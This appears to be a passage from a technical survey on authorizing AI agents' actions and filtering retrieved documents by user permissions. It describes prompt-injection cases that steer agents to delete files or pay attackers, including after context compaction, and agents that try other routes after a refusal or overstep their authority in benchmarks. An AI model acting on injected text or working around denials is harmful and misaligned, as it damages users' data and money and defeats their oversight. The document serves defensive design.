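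The service needs both checks in step 3. If it checked only the task, a mistaken tuple could let the agent delete Ben's document, and if it checked only Anne, the agent would have all her rights again.

An agent might also try to use a task that belongs to another agent. OpenFGA's answer is a rule that requires two facts, in this form:

```text
define can_call: [task] and task from calling_agent
```

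The task must have permission to call the tool and must belong to the agent making the call. The service identifies that agent in a contextual tuple, which it sends with the check and doesn't store. It must take the agent's identity from a verified credential, because a model that could choose the identity could impersonate the right agent. Auth0, which sells a hosted service of this kind, says the task should also be tied to its user, so that an agent working for one person can't use a task another person created.

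Expiry uses a condition stored with the tuple:

current time < grant time + duration

If the host crashes before it deletes the tuples, the condition still ends the access after ten minutes. A similar condition can limit how often a task calls a tool, but the application has to keep the count and send it with each check. Suppose the limit is two calls and the agent has made one. If it makes two more at the same moment, both checks may receive a count of one and pass. A reliable limit therefore needs a counter that reserves each call before the check.

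When a task needs another permission, the host can ask the user. OpenFGA shows how to store her answer for the current session or for all of that agent's later sessions, as with MiniScope's "Always allow". A sub-agent can share its parent's task and all of that task's permissions, or get a new task with fewer.

### When the data or the service fails

OpenFGA's *Direct Access* states that without relationship tuples, any check will fail. If the document service saves a new file but crashes before it writes the owner tuple, the author can't delete her own file and will probably complain. A leftover tuple is harder to notice. If Ben stops sharing the folder but the service fails to delete Anne's viewer tuple, neither of them sees an error, and her agent can still read his files.

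A missing tuple can also grant access when a rule contains an exclusion. Suppose all employees may view a document except those with a `blocked` tuple. If a blocked employee's tuple is lost, that employee can view the document.

Outdated answers cause similar trouble. According to OpenFGA's *Query Consistency Modes*, caching is off by default, so every check uses the current database. With caching on, a check may miss a recent change unless the service requests higher consistency, which is slower. OpenFGA suggests requesting it only for recently modified objects. As of September 2026, its sample code appears to have the two branches reversed, so that it uses the cache just after a change and the database later. The method also misses changes to other objects that affect access, because removing Anne from a folder doesn't alter the modification dates of the documents in it. OpenFGA has no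 equivalent of the zookie yet. SpiceDB, another system based on Zanzibar, has one, but its developer, AuthZed, says that by default checks may miss changes from about the last 5 seconds.

If the authorization service doesn't respond, the document service must either stop work or let requests through unchecked. Pang and colleagues assume that services will deny access, which is why they made high availability a design goal. They report availability above 99.999% over three years, though they counted a routine request as successful if the reply came within 5 seconds. Millstone and colleagues also block the call when their gateway can't load its policy or establish the agent's identity. Letting unchecked requests through would give an attacker a reason to overload the authorization service, and an agent that follows injected instructions could generate much of that load itself. To reduce the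 disruption, a service could accept recent cached decisions for reading while refusing all deletions, though it would then rely on old permissions for a short time.

### After a refusal

A refusal can reveal that a file exists. Suppose Anne has no access to a file called `layoffs-2027`. If the service returns status 403 (forbidden) for that file and 404 (not found) for files that don't exist, her agent can discover which files exist by trying names, and an injected instruction could cause it to do so. HTTP allows a server to return 404 in both cases. The service can return 403 for document 42 because Anne can already see that it exists. The service should check `viewer` first and reveal a document's existence only if that check passes.

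Millstone and colleagues return an equally uninformative failure for every denial, omitting the policy's name and the reason. They warn that counts, rankings, error messages and response times can still reveal information. In one of their trials, an agent learned about hidden records from the number of rows returned after filtering. Vague refusals also affect honest users, because the agent can't explain to Anne what went wrong. The service can record the reason in a log that the agent can't read.

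An agent may also look for another way to finish its task. Vuppala's assistant tried to change a permission directly, and models in ToolPrivBench turned to more powerful tools after weaker ones returned errors. After the refusal in case B, Anne's agent might try to delete the whole folder, run a shell command, or ask another agent with wider access to delete the document. If Ben had let Anne edit the document, the agent could replace its contents with a blank page. Each of these operations has its own check, and document 42 is safe only if every check works. Deleting a folder, for instance, should require permission to delete every document inside it.

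Operations that change relationships need particular care because they can change the result of a later check. In the sample model in OpenFGA's documentation, the owner of a folder also owns every document in it. If a service used that model and let any viewer move files, Anne's agent could move document 42 into a folder she owns. Anne would then own the document, and the next check would allow the deletion. The model for case B avoids this because ownership doesn't pass down from folders, but the service should still require ownership before letting anyone move or share a document.

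The host can also stop the agent as soon as a service refuses a destructive action. This would interrupt some tasks that the agent could have finished by permitted means, but it would prevent the agent from trying one operation after another until it found one that someone forgot to protect.

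## Authorizing the arguments and the task

In case C, the scope check and the ownership check both pass, although Anne asked only for a summary. OpenFGA's task tuples can limit the agent to what her task needs, but a tuple that merely lets a task call a payment tool is too broad. If Anne asks her agent to pay a plumber $80, the tuple also permits a payment of $800 to a stranger. To refuse the $800 payment, a service has to check the call's arguments, here the amount and the payee.

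Agents also exceed their authority when no attacker is involved. *DelegationBench* (2026) cites results from AuthorizationBench, a set of 286 tasks based on 44 real cases of agents doing so. Agents running on four models overstepped in 10.5% to 26.6% of runs, and more often under ordinary pressure than under prompt injection. Agents that asked the user first overstepped less often.

### Naming one action on one object

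Rich Authorization Requests (RAR), which the IETF published as RFC 9396 in May 2023, let a client ask for a specific action instead of a scope. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, give a transfer of 45 euros to one merchant as an example of a request that scopes can't express. A request to delete document 42 might be:

```json
[
  {
    "type": "document_access",
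    "locations": ["docs.example"],
    "actions": ["delete"],
    "identifier": "document-42"
  }
]
```

The `type` field determines which other fields the request may contain. The host sends this request in place of a scope at the start of the authorization code flow. The authorization server uses it to build Anne's consent screen, which can name document 42. If she agrees, the document service receives the approved details in the token or through introspection and compares them with each call. If the host has asked only to read the files in the folder, the injected deletion fails as in case A.

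A RAR token may be usable more than once. The standard's sample payment token lasts an hour, and none of its fields limits the number of payments, so the payment service has to keep its own record. In Biometric Update, Vuppala describes such a record for access requests. It stores the agent, the user's account, the dashboard and the one permitted action, and the receiving system accepts a matching request once. If the reply gets lost and the agent repeats the request, the system returns the original tracking number instead of creating a second request.

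RAR requires each service's developers to define the request types, design the consent screens and write the code that enforces the details. Lodderstedt and colleagues note that RAR has no standard way to compare two requests, because each API gives the fields its own meaning. For example, `write` may include `read` in one API but not in another. An authorization server must compare requests when it narrows tokens for sub-agents, so it needs separate rules for each request type.

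Zehavi (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling*, points out that RAR also gives clients no way to discover how to build a valid request, so developers have to agree on the format beforehand. This suits a bank and its partners better than an agent that finds its tools at run time. Zehavi proposes that servers publish the formats and return an `insufficient_authorization_details` error containing the details the client needs.

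One request can list many objects, so Anne could approve thirty files on a single screen. Approval takes more steps when a call's arguments depend on an earlier result, because the host has to go back to the authorization server before that call, get Anne's consent and collect a new token. In a test set of 100 tasks by Sharma and colleagues, 44 took at least three tool calls and 26 took at least five. A user who approved every call would have to check intermediate values that she never chose, such as an account balance.

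### Approval the agent cannot give itself

Some agents control a browser in which the user is already logged in. Such an agent could open the consent screen and approve the request itself, and the authorization server would record the approval as the user's. For riskier actions, Vuppala recommends a confirmation that the agent can't produce, such as a passkey tap or a biometric check that detects a live person. He adds that the record should state what the user saw.

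Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), an OpenID standard, moves the question to a separate device:

1. The host sends the authorization server a request that identifies Anne. It can include RAR details, such as the deletion of document 42.
2. The authorization server contacts Anne on her phone.
3. She reads the request and approves or refuses it there.
4. If she approves, the host can collect a token.

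The agent can start this process but can't finish it without control of the phone. An agent that reads Anne's text messages could defeat a design that sends her a code by text.

Step-up authentication is an OAuth extension that lets a service reject a call because the user's login is too old or too weak, and ask for a new one. It is separate from MCP's step-up authorization, which adds missing scopes. Requiring a new login would help when an agent tries to delete a database three hours after its user connected it. But a recent login shows only that Anne was present. If she used her passkey a minute ago to open her calendar, the injected deletion could still pass. The service has to tie the new login to the specific action, which it can do by combining step-up authentication with RAR.

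A gateway can also hold a call while it waits for an approver's decision. Millstone and colleagues require a channel that the agent can neither read nor forge, and an approval tied to every part of the call that matters to the policy. Otherwise the agent could get approval to delete one document and then delete another. Their gateway denies the call if no decision arrives in time. The approver can release the call but can't rewrite it or override a denial by the data's owner. Their evaluation didn't cover human approval in production.

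All these designs depend on Anne reading what she approves. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people see so many prompts that they stop paying close attention. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of this coding agent approve 97% of its permission prompts. Most of the prompts probably concern safe commands, so users could approve that many even if they read each one carefully.

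In a more direct test, Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to take part in a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers worked in a test environment, where they had less to lose than on their own projects. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was replacing these prompts with an automated classifier by default. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, but Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

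Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. The difference suggests that people think harder when asked once about the whole job than when asked dozens of times about its steps, though a plan may simply contain more to disagree with.

### Rules derived from the task

A program can also derive rules from the user's request and apply them to each call without asking her. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, put a checker of this kind between the agent and its tools. Each rule names a tool and can set conditions on its arguments, such as an exact value or a pattern. The checker blocks any call that no rule allows. For Anne's summary, it could work like this:

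1. Before the agent reads anything, an LLM turns her request into a policy. It allows `list_folder` for the folder `reports` and `read_document` for any document.
2. When the folder listing arrives, the LLM proposes to limit `read_document` to the files in the listing. This only removes permissions, so the checker applies the change at once.
3. The stranger's file then fools the LLM into proposing a rule for `delete_document(id=42)`. The checker finds that this would permit a new call and holds the change for approval.

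If *C*(*P*) is the set of calls that policy *P* permits, the checker applies a new policy *P′* automatically only when

*C*(*P′*) ⊆ *C*(*P*).

An SMT solver, a program that checks whether logical conditions can all be true at once, makes this comparison without a language model. A developer can configure the system to refuse every expansion, send each one to a person, or approve them all. With automatic approval, the new rule in step 3 would take effect and the deletion would go through.

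On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without the checker and 1.0% with it. On the Agent Security Bench, another set of attacks on agents, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Shi and colleagues report that agents remained about as useful on both benchmarks. Only 6% of the policy updates on AgentDojo needed approval, so there were far fewer prompts than if every call had required one.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent checks only tool calls, so an attack that corrupts the agent's written answer gets through. The paper also notes that Progent's guarantees depend on a correct policy. If the LLM writes a payment rule that doesn't restrict the payee, the checker will let the agent pay anyone.

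### Checking a call against the task

Sharma and colleagues move the check to the services that receive the calls. In their system, Precise Task-Scoped Implicit Authorization (PAuth), the user authorizes whatever calls her task implies by submitting it. Their main example is a request to pay a quarter of the user's Citi balance from her Chase account. From this task, Chase derives a description of the transfer it should expect, which the researchers call a slice:

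```text
Chase.transfer(USER_ID, CITI_ID, Citi.getBalance(USER_ID) / 4)
```

The slice contains a formula because nobody knows the amount yet. The payment then proceeds as follows:

1. The user signs the text of the task, and a proxy sends it to both banks with descriptions of the available tools.
2. An LLM at Chase translates the task into a short program. Chase never runs this program. Ordinary code extracts the parts that determine the transfer, including any conditions, and turns them into the slice.
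3. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $400 in an envelope, a signed record that ties the value to the call that produced it.
4. The agent asks Chase to transfer $100 to Citi and attaches the envelope.
5. Chase verifies Citi's signature, puts 400 into the slice and computes 400 / 4 = 100. The amount and the payee match, so the transfer goes through.

If the agent asks for $101, or for $100 to someone else, the call doesn't match. Chase then asks the user whether she wants that exact transfer. The agent can't invent a balance of $404 to justify the extra dollar, because it doesn't have Citi's signing key.

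The LLM at Chase doesn't read files or web pages, so the stranger's text can't reach it that way. But it receives tool descriptions from every connected server. A malicious server might hide instructions in its tool descriptions, and the researchers' tests don't include this attack.

To evaluate PAuth, Sharma and colleagues built a benchmark called AuthBench from AgentDojo's tasks and five new shopping tasks. They ran 100 ordinary tasks and 634 adversarial calls, which changed amounts or payees, used tools that the task didn't need, or skipped a condition such as a budget limit. PAuth accepted all 100 tasks and blocked all 634 calls. "Blocked" here means that the service asked the user, so a careless approval could still let the call through. (*DelegationBench* mentions another benchmark from 2026 called AuthBench, by Yan and colleagues, which tests how well coding agents write file-access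 policies.)

The paper also states that an operator-level scope, such as one for transfers, would allow every adversarial call that kept the right tool but changed its arguments. It gives no separate results for OAuth, but the outcome follows because such a scope doesn't limit the arguments.

The perfect score for ordinary tasks depends on how the researchers worded them. They rewrote tasks that were vague or referred to a file, for instance by adding the new amount to "update my rent payment". With AgentDojo's original wording, PAuth accepted 71 of the 100 tasks without prompting the user. The same researchers designed the system, rewrote the tasks and chose the adversarial calls. Two of them also checked by hand that the slices were correct.

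PAuth assumes that the task is unambiguous, that every participating service can run an LLM, and that the LLM translates the task correctly. In tests, four models translated every task correctly, at a cost of $0.002 to $0.038 per task. Sharma and colleagues expect most translation errors to block a legitimate call, since a wrong rule would rarely match an attacker's call. But an error that left out the budget condition could still permit a purchase the user didn't want.

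The user also has to review the task carefully before she signs it. Suppose she asks the agent to email her balance to the third address in her contacts file. The agent can look up the address and put it into the task, highlighted for her to check. If a stranger has altered the file, she has to notice that the address is wrong. Every service that receives the task can also read its text, so users lose some privacy.

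In case C, the document service would find no deletion in Anne's task, so it would ask her about deleting document 42. PAuth fits her actual task less well. It treats LLM-written text as a value that no service can predict, so saving the summary would probably require her approval too.

### Whether finer scopes could close the gap

Sharma and colleagues argue that OAuth scopes, however fine-grained, cannot replace a check against the task. A bank with 1,000 payees and 500 possible amounts would need 500,000 scopes to cover every combination. Because amounts vary continuously, the bank would have to use ranges such as `transfer_up_to_500`, which would permit a $499 transfer when the user asked for $100. A scope also couldn't specify an amount such as a quarter of a balance at another bank, because that amount isn't fixed.

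RAR avoids the need for a separate scope for each combination of payee and amount, because it carries both as data. Lodderstedt and colleagues designed it for this kind of payment. Vuppala considers RAR and token exchange sufficient building blocks, provided the organisation decides what users may delegate and the receiving system enforces that decision. Hagverdiyev's experiment with task-specific tokens also supports finer grants, although the researcher had worked out the limits beforehand.

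Sharma and colleagues accept that RAR can carry exact values, but object that the host must know those values when it asks for consent, so a task with several dependent calls turns into a series of confirmations. Millstone and colleagues write that these mechanisms help when the authorization service knows the agent's assignment and every service behind it can enforce the result.

The payment of a quarter of the balance shows what each method requires:

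| Method | How the amount is fixed | What the user must do |
|---|---|---|
| Scope for transfers | It isn't | Approve transfers in general |
| RAR | The host reads the balance and requests $100 | Check and approve $100 to Citi |
| Progent | An LLM adds the amount to a rule after reading the balance | Approve any expansion of the policy |
| PAuth | Chase computes it from Citi's signed balance | Review and sign the task |

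RAR can therefore close the gap when the user states the payee and the amount herself. For computed values, it needs either another question to the user or a way to express the calculation. RFC 9396 lets an API define its own fields, so a bank could add one for a formula. The bank would also need something like PAuth's envelopes, because it couldn't otherwise trust the balance the agent supplied.

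### When a summary replaces the request

A policy derived from the user's request is only as reliable as the system's record of that request. PAuth has the user sign the task, whereas Progent reads the latest user message in the conversation, which the user may not have written if the session is long. When a conversation nears the limit of what the model can read, many hosts compact it by having a model summarize the earlier turns. Fei, Fei and colleagues recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and Codex (*LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, November 2026). Both products inserted the summary as a user message every time.

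In one of the paper's examples, a user asks a banking agent what she spent in March. A transaction record contains an instruction to pay an attacker, and Progent blocks the transfer. After the context is compacted, the summary lists the blocked transfer as unfinished work. The LLM that writes the next policy mistakes this for the user's request and permits one transfer to the attacker.

The problem can occur even when the user gives an explicit instruction. In another test, the user gave her landlord's account number and asked what a notice said. The notice came from an attacker and listed a different account number, but it contained no instructions. After compaction, she asked the agent to pay the rent. Policies written from the summary permitted a payment to the attacker's account in 290 of 320 cases (91%), and in 59% when a stronger model wrote them. Policies written from the user's own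 messages never permitted this. When Fei and colleagues let an agent act under the policies based on summaries, it paid the attacker in 33 of 80 runs.

Strong models usually recognised injected commands while summarising. They marked them as suspicious in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept the attacker's account or address. An account number in a notice is harder to recognise because genuine notices contain account numbers too. Fei and colleagues prove a limit for any system that sees only the text, without a reliable record of who wrote it. Let *p* be the probability that its policy permits a payment to the account in a genuine notice, and *q* the probability for a forged one. Then

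*p* − *q* ≤ *d*,

where *d* measures how different the two kinds of text are, from 0 for indistinguishable to 1 for texts that never overlap. If the attacker copies the genuine format perfectly, *d* is 0, and the system can't refuse forged notices more often than genuine ones.

Progent as released writes its starting policy once per session, so a later summary can't replace it. Fei and colleagues had Progent write a new policy for each request because a fixed one is impractical in long sessions. The agent completed the user's second task in 7 of 60 sessions with a fixed policy and in 41 of 60 with a new one. The fixed policy can still change during a session, because Progent's own scripts apply updates without confirmation. In 8 of 80 sessions, an update added a payment to the attacker's account before any compaction took place.

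In the proposed remedy, the LLM that writes the policy reads only the user's messages, while the agent continues to work from the summary. The host tags each user message with a keyed hash when it arrives and carries the messages unchanged through compaction. Before the policy-writing LLM produces a new policy, a gate checks that all the messages are present, unaltered and in order. The order check stops an attacker from replaying an old payment request, and the completeness check stops an attacker from dropping a cancellation. If any check fails, the new policy permits nothing.

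In 40 attacked runs with the summary in the user's position, 7 of the attacker's actions succeeded without the gate and none with it. These were replayed benchmark sessions, and the researchers haven't yet built the gate into a production agent. OpenAI has made a simpler change in Codex, whose automated reviewer has attributed summaries to the assistant since 15 October. When the researchers rewrote saved summaries to claim that the user wanted to pay the attacker, the reviewer approved 5 of 33 payments before the change and none after it.

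The gate can't check details that the user leaves to a document. If Anne tells her agent to pay the account in her landlord's notice, her messages contain no account number to compare with the one in the notice. Fei and colleagues suggest authenticating the source of such values, for example through signed tool outputs. A signature from Anne's mail server wouldn't be enough, because it would prove only that the server delivered the notice, which a stranger could have written.

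## Filtering retrieved documents by the user's permissions

The checks described so far apply to calls that reach a service. Many assistants also read company documents through a search index, which holds its own copies of the text. A program with access to every file usually builds the index in advance, so a search never reaches the document service that would check Anne's permissions. Suppose the index includes `layoffs-2027`, a file Anne is not allowed to open. She asks about next year's staffing, and the retriever (the program that searches the index) finds a passage from that file. The passage goes to the model unless the retriever or the database removes it first.

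### Relevance ignores permission

To build the index, a program cuts each document into chunks, often a few paragraphs long. An embedding model turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers, so that chunks with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. When Anne asks a question, the retriever turns it into a vector in the same way and looks for the closest chunks. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity,

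sim(*q*, *d*) = (*q* · *d*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*d*‖),

where *q* is the vector of the question and *d* the vector of a chunk. The user doesn't appear in this formula. If a manager who may read `layoffs-2027` and Anne, who may not, ask the same question, they get the same ranking.

Keyword search has the same gap, as Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, point out. They define secure retrieval as returning the documents that are both relevant and permitted:

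{*d* ∈ *D* : relevance(*q*, *d*) > *θ* and *P*(*u*, *d*) = permit}

Here *D* is the collection, *θ* is the relevance threshold, and *P* is the policy that determines whether user *u* may read document *d*.

If a retriever returns every document above a relevance threshold, it can check relevance and permission in either order and get the same documents. Most retrievers instead return a fixed number of chunks, so the order matters. If the retriever takes the five best chunks and then removes the forbidden ones, Anne may get none. If it removes the forbidden chunks first and then takes the five best, she gets five, if she may read that many. Both orders keep `layoffs-2027` from her, but only the second reliably finds the documents she is allowed to use.

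### Why the filter comes before the prompt

If the model receives every document, an instruction not to reveal restricted files is no more reliable than any other rule in the agent's standing instructions. Arceo and Narsing assume that the model may leak anything in its input, and require the system to separate users' data before assembling the prompt. OpenFGA's *RAG Authorization* gives the same advice and warns that the model will summarise a forbidden document for whoever asks. Anne's ordinary question about staffing is enough to cause such a leak, without any attack.

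*Authorization Before Retrieval*, a 2026 essay, notes that the application, rather than the user, selects the extra text in a RAG prompt, so the application has to check that the user may see that text.

Filtering the model's answer is harder because the model can reword what it has read. In *Protection Is Not One Event*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a guard that removed short word sequences matching a protected source. It eliminated verbatim copying of 20-token passages (a token is a word or part of a word). But an attacker who could ask three questions, adapting each to the previous replies, still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts from a system that used Qwen3-8B. One question recovered only 3.3%, so a single-question test would have missed most of the leakage.

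A more sophisticated output filter could look for restricted facts instead of exact text, but it would have to recognise them in any wording. If the retriever drops the restricted chunks before the model runs, the model doesn't have them to reword. It can still repeat what it learned in training, which no retrieval filter controls.

### Searching first and checking afterwards

The simplest method is post-filtering, which OpenFGA describes as the most common approach. For Anne's question, it works as follows:

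1. When the indexing program cuts up a document, it stores the document's identifier, such as `document:42`, with every chunk.
2. The retriever fetches more chunks than the model needs, for example 25 candidates for a final selection of five.
3. It collects the identifiers and sends them to the authorization service in one batch, which runs the Check operation for each document.
4. It discards every chunk whose document failed the check.
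5. It passes up to five of the remaining chunks to the model, the most relevant first.

In OpenFGA's example, a search on behalf of a user named Carl returns three documents. Only `document:roadmap` passes the permission check, so the retriever drops the other two.

In simplified Python, the retriever might look like this:

```python
def retrieve(user, question, k=5, m=25):
    candidates = index.search(embed(question), limit=m)
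    ids = {c.document_id for c in candidates if c.document_id}
    allowed = batch_check(user, "viewer", ids)
    permitted = [c for c in candidates if c.document_id in allowed]
    return permitted[:k]
```

Several chunks often come from the same document, but `ids` is a set, so the retriever checks each document only once. As with the deletion check, `user` must come from Anne's validated token. Text hidden in a file can then change what the agent searches for, but not whose permissions the retriever checks.

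Auth0's FGARetriever implements this pattern by wrapping an existing retriever. The developer supplies a function that converts each candidate document into a query to the authorization service, specifying the user, the relation and the object. AuthZed offers a similar retriever for SpiceDB.

Some chunks may have no identifier, perhaps because a developer added them to the index before permissions mattered. The code above drops them, since an empty identifier can't be in `allowed`. With FGARetriever, the outcome depends on the developer's function, where a Python template with a missing value would produce a check on `document:None`. Normally no relationship tuple mentions that object, so the check fails and the retriever drops the chunk. But if the program that writes the tuples has the same bug, it may record Anne as the owner of `document:None`, and she could then read every chunk in the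 index that has no identifier. Rejecting a missing identifier before the check is safer.

Letting unlabelled chunks through can expose protected text. Liu and colleagues removed 12.5% of the labels in their test system and configured it to allow unlabelled chunks. The model then copied protected passages word for word in 9.4% to 12.5% of cases, although the filter had blocked unauthorized documents when the labels were complete.

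Post-filtering also protects only the steps that come after it. The retriever still handles the forbidden text, which may end up in a debugging log or a cache. If a model reorders the candidates by relevance before the check, it receives the forbidden text too.

In their survey, Liu and colleagues cite Namboothiri (2026), a paper on authorization in multi-agent RAG systems, as showing that retrieving first and filtering afterwards exposes unauthorized context in 86.1% of base queries. Since a working post-filter keeps every forbidden chunk out of the prompt, this figure may count queries in which the first search fetched forbidden text before the filter ran. The survey doesn't say at which stage Namboothiri counted the exposure, so the 86.1% shouldn't be compared with rates of forbidden text reaching a model or a user.

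### How many documents survive

Post-filtering can leave the model with too little to answer from. Suppose Anne may read a share *p* of the chunks in the index, and that her permission has nothing to do with how relevant a chunk is. If the retriever fetches *m* candidates, the number she may read averages

*mp*,

and the chance that she may read none of them is

(1 − *p*)^*m*.

With 25 candidates and *p* = 0.01, an average of 0.25 chunks survive, and 0.99²⁵ ≈ 0.78. The model gets no documents at all 78% of the time. The result changes quickly with *p*:

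| Share Anne may read | Average left of 25 | Chance of none | Chance of at least five | Candidates needed for an average of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5 | Under 0.01% | Over 99.9% | 10 |
| 10% | 2.5 | 7% | 10% | 50 |
| 1% | 0.25 | 78% | Under 0.01% | 500 |

At *p* = 0.01, 500 candidates include five permitted chunks on average, but they include at least five only about 56% of the time. The retriever would need just over 900 candidates to raise that to 95%.

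If at least five chunks pass the permission check, and the search ranked its candidates correctly, the results are as good as if the search had covered only Anne's documents. Any permitted chunk outside the candidates is less relevant than every chunk inside them, so the best five that pass are also the best five Anne may read. The retriever can therefore start with 25 candidates and double the number until five pass. It also needs a stopping rule, because Anne may have access to fewer than five chunks on the subject. Corkrean (2026), in slides for a conference on open-source software in finance, suggests stopping once the retriever has enough results or the remaining candidates fall below a minimum similarity.

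Zhong, Lentz and colleagues (2025), in *HoneyBee*, observed the same relationship in a real index. They measured recall, the share of the best permitted results that a search actually returns. When the search considers few candidates, their formula for the recall of a top-*k* search is

recall ≈ *mp* / *k*,

and recall levels off as *m* grows. For ten results and *p* = 0.01, *mp* doesn't reach *k* until *m* is 1,000. Zhong and colleagues describe this as a typical upper limit on the search setting in databases such as pgvector, an extension that adds vector search to PostgreSQL.

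Arceo and Narsing measured a much steeper loss. They used sqlite-vec, a small database that couldn't apply the permission condition during the search, and fetched five times as many candidates as they needed. Recall for the top five results was 1.000 in an index of 100 chunks, 0.100 at 1,000, 0.010 at 10,000 and 0.002 at 50,000. The search leaked no unauthorized chunks at any index size.

Recall falls when other people's documents make up a growing share of the index, not simply because the index grows. If a department kept a third of the chunks as the index grew, about eight of any 25 candidates would still belong to it. All four measured values equal 100 divided by the number of chunks, as might happen if the user kept the same 100 chunks while everyone else's multiplied. But with 100 readable chunks out of 50,000, *mp*/*k* is 0.01, five times the value in the test. This regular pattern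 probably reflects how the researchers built the data, so the results show that post-filtering can fail badly but can't be used to predict how badly it would fail in a particular company.

Assuming that permission and relevance are independent also underestimates how many chunks pass the filter for many questions. Anne mostly asks about her own projects, whose documents she may read, so more than *mp* chunks will usually pass. The assumption overestimates the number when she asks about another department's work.

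*Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) reports a case in which post-filtering had the same recall as systems that applied permissions before ranking. The study tested filters on an agent's stored memories, some of which the current user wasn't entitled to see. The post-filter checked 20 items, and each history contained only eight distractors, so the permitted items were always among the candidates. Without any filter, 82% of the 100,000 contexts contained at least one forbidden item, and recall of the permitted ones was lower because forbidden items took up places in the results.

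### Listing first and searching afterwards

Pre-filtering reverses the order:

1. The retriever asks the authorization service which documents Anne may view. In OpenFGA, the operation for this is list-objects, which takes a user, a relation and a type of object and returns every match.
2. The retriever sends the identifiers to the vector database as a filter.
3. The database searches only those documents and returns the five closest chunks.

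Suppose Anne may read 200 of the company's 20,000 documents. A post-filter with 25 candidates would often leave her with nothing, but a list of 200 identifiers is short, and a search restricted to those documents finds her best five. The database might not need its index for a set this small. Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra (2026), in *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing*, found that comparing the question with every vector was faster than using an index for groups below roughly 2,600 to 3,000 vectors. It also avoids the risk that an approximate index will miss a close match.

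The list becomes unwieldy when Anne may read many files. With 20,000 permitted files, it would again take up about 740 kilobytes, this time on every search, and the authorization service would have to check all her groups and folders to produce it. The retriever could reuse a list for a few minutes, but it would then miss recent permission changes. If the service limits how many results it returns, her searches leave out the documents past that limit without warning. This doesn't expose any document she may not read, but the agent may tell her that no document covers her question when one does.

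Pre-filtering therefore suits users who can read only a small part of the collection, while post-filtering suits those who can read most of it. OpenFGA also describes a variant of post-filtering that calls list-objects once and keeps only the search candidates that appear in the returned list. This replaces the individual checks but finds no more permitted documents than ordinary post-filtering, because the search has already chosen its candidates.

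### Letting the database apply the condition

With predicate pushdown, the retriever sends the permission condition along with the question, and the database applies it during the search. If each chunk has a tag for the department that owns it, the request might be:

```sql
SELECT content
FROM chunks
WHERE department = 'finance'
ORDER BY embedding <=> :question
LIMIT 5;
```

The `<=>` operator computes the distance between two vectors. Text that the user isn't allowed to read never leaves the database, and the retriever doesn't have to send a long list of documents.

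Many vector databases use an index called HNSW, a graph that links each vector to some of its neighbours. A search starts at one point and keeps moving to vectors closer to the question. If it skips vectors the user isn't permitted to see, it can get stuck, because the only path to a permitted one may run through them. ACORN, an index that Han and colleagues describe, gives each vector a longer list of neighbours so that the permitted ones stay connected to each other.

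Other databases run the search normally and then discard the rows that fail the condition, which is post-filtering inside the database. Zhong and colleagues report that PostgreSQL's row-level security worked this way in their tests with pgvector. But Arceo and Narsing recommend pgvector as a database that supports pushdown, and say that such databases keep a recall of 1.000 at any size. A developer can't tell from the SQL condition alone which description fits a given query, but can find out by searching as a user who may read very little and comparing the results with an exhaustive scan.

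With row-level security, an administrator attaches the condition to the table, so developers don't have to write it into each query as in the example above. PostgreSQL applies the condition to every query, so a developer who forgets the `WHERE` line doesn't expose the whole table. By default, PostgreSQL exempts superusers and the table's owner, so the retriever has to connect through an ordinary account.

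Budigi and Sirigiri (2026), in *Beyond Similarity Search*, argue for keeping documents, vectors and permissions in one PostgreSQL database. They compared this with a design that searches one table for similar vectors, looks up the metadata in another and combines the results in application code. In a test with 50,000 documents and 20 tenants (separate customers or departments on one system), the split design leaked another tenant's data in 2 of 1,000 queries, and the unified design leaked none.

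The 0.2% is two queries, and it came from filter bugs that the researchers simulated, so it doesn't estimate how often real applications leak. Their printed unified query also uses ordinary `WHERE` conditions, which a developer could leave out just as easily as a filter in application code. Row-level security would justify their claim that nobody can forget the filter, but the printed query doesn't show it. The unified design was faster when queries included tenant and category conditions (median 0.46 milliseconds versus 1.77). The researchers didn't report recall, so some of the faster searches may have missed permitted documents.

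Pushdown also needs a condition that the database can evaluate from its own data. A department tag is easy to store with each chunk. But if Anne may read a file because her team can view its parent folder, her access depends on relationships that the authorization service holds. Copying the resulting permissions onto every chunk would mean updating thousands of chunks whenever someone joins a team.

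Corkrean recommends filtering by a broad, easily computed condition during the search, then running a live permission check on each candidate. Suppose 20 organisations of equal size share an index, and Anne may read 0.5% of all chunks, all in her own organisation. Filtering by organisation raises her share of the searchable chunks to 10%, so the retriever needs 50 candidates instead of 1,000 to find an average of five she may read. The live check still handles folders and individual sharing.

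### Leakage with and without a filter

Arceo and Narsing tested retrieval filters in OGX, an open-source server for AI applications. They created 300 synthetic documents for three tenants (finance, engineering and legal) and sent 300 questions in which a user from one tenant asked for another's documents. Without a filter, 98% to 100% of these questions returned at least one forbidden chunk, while none did with a filter.

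The rate without a filter is high partly because each probe asked for something the user wasn't allowed to see, and a good search engine should find what it is asked for. In a separate benchmark, where documents from different tenants had nearly identical vectors, 52% of queries leaked. Neither figure measures how often employees' everyday questions would turn up forbidden files.

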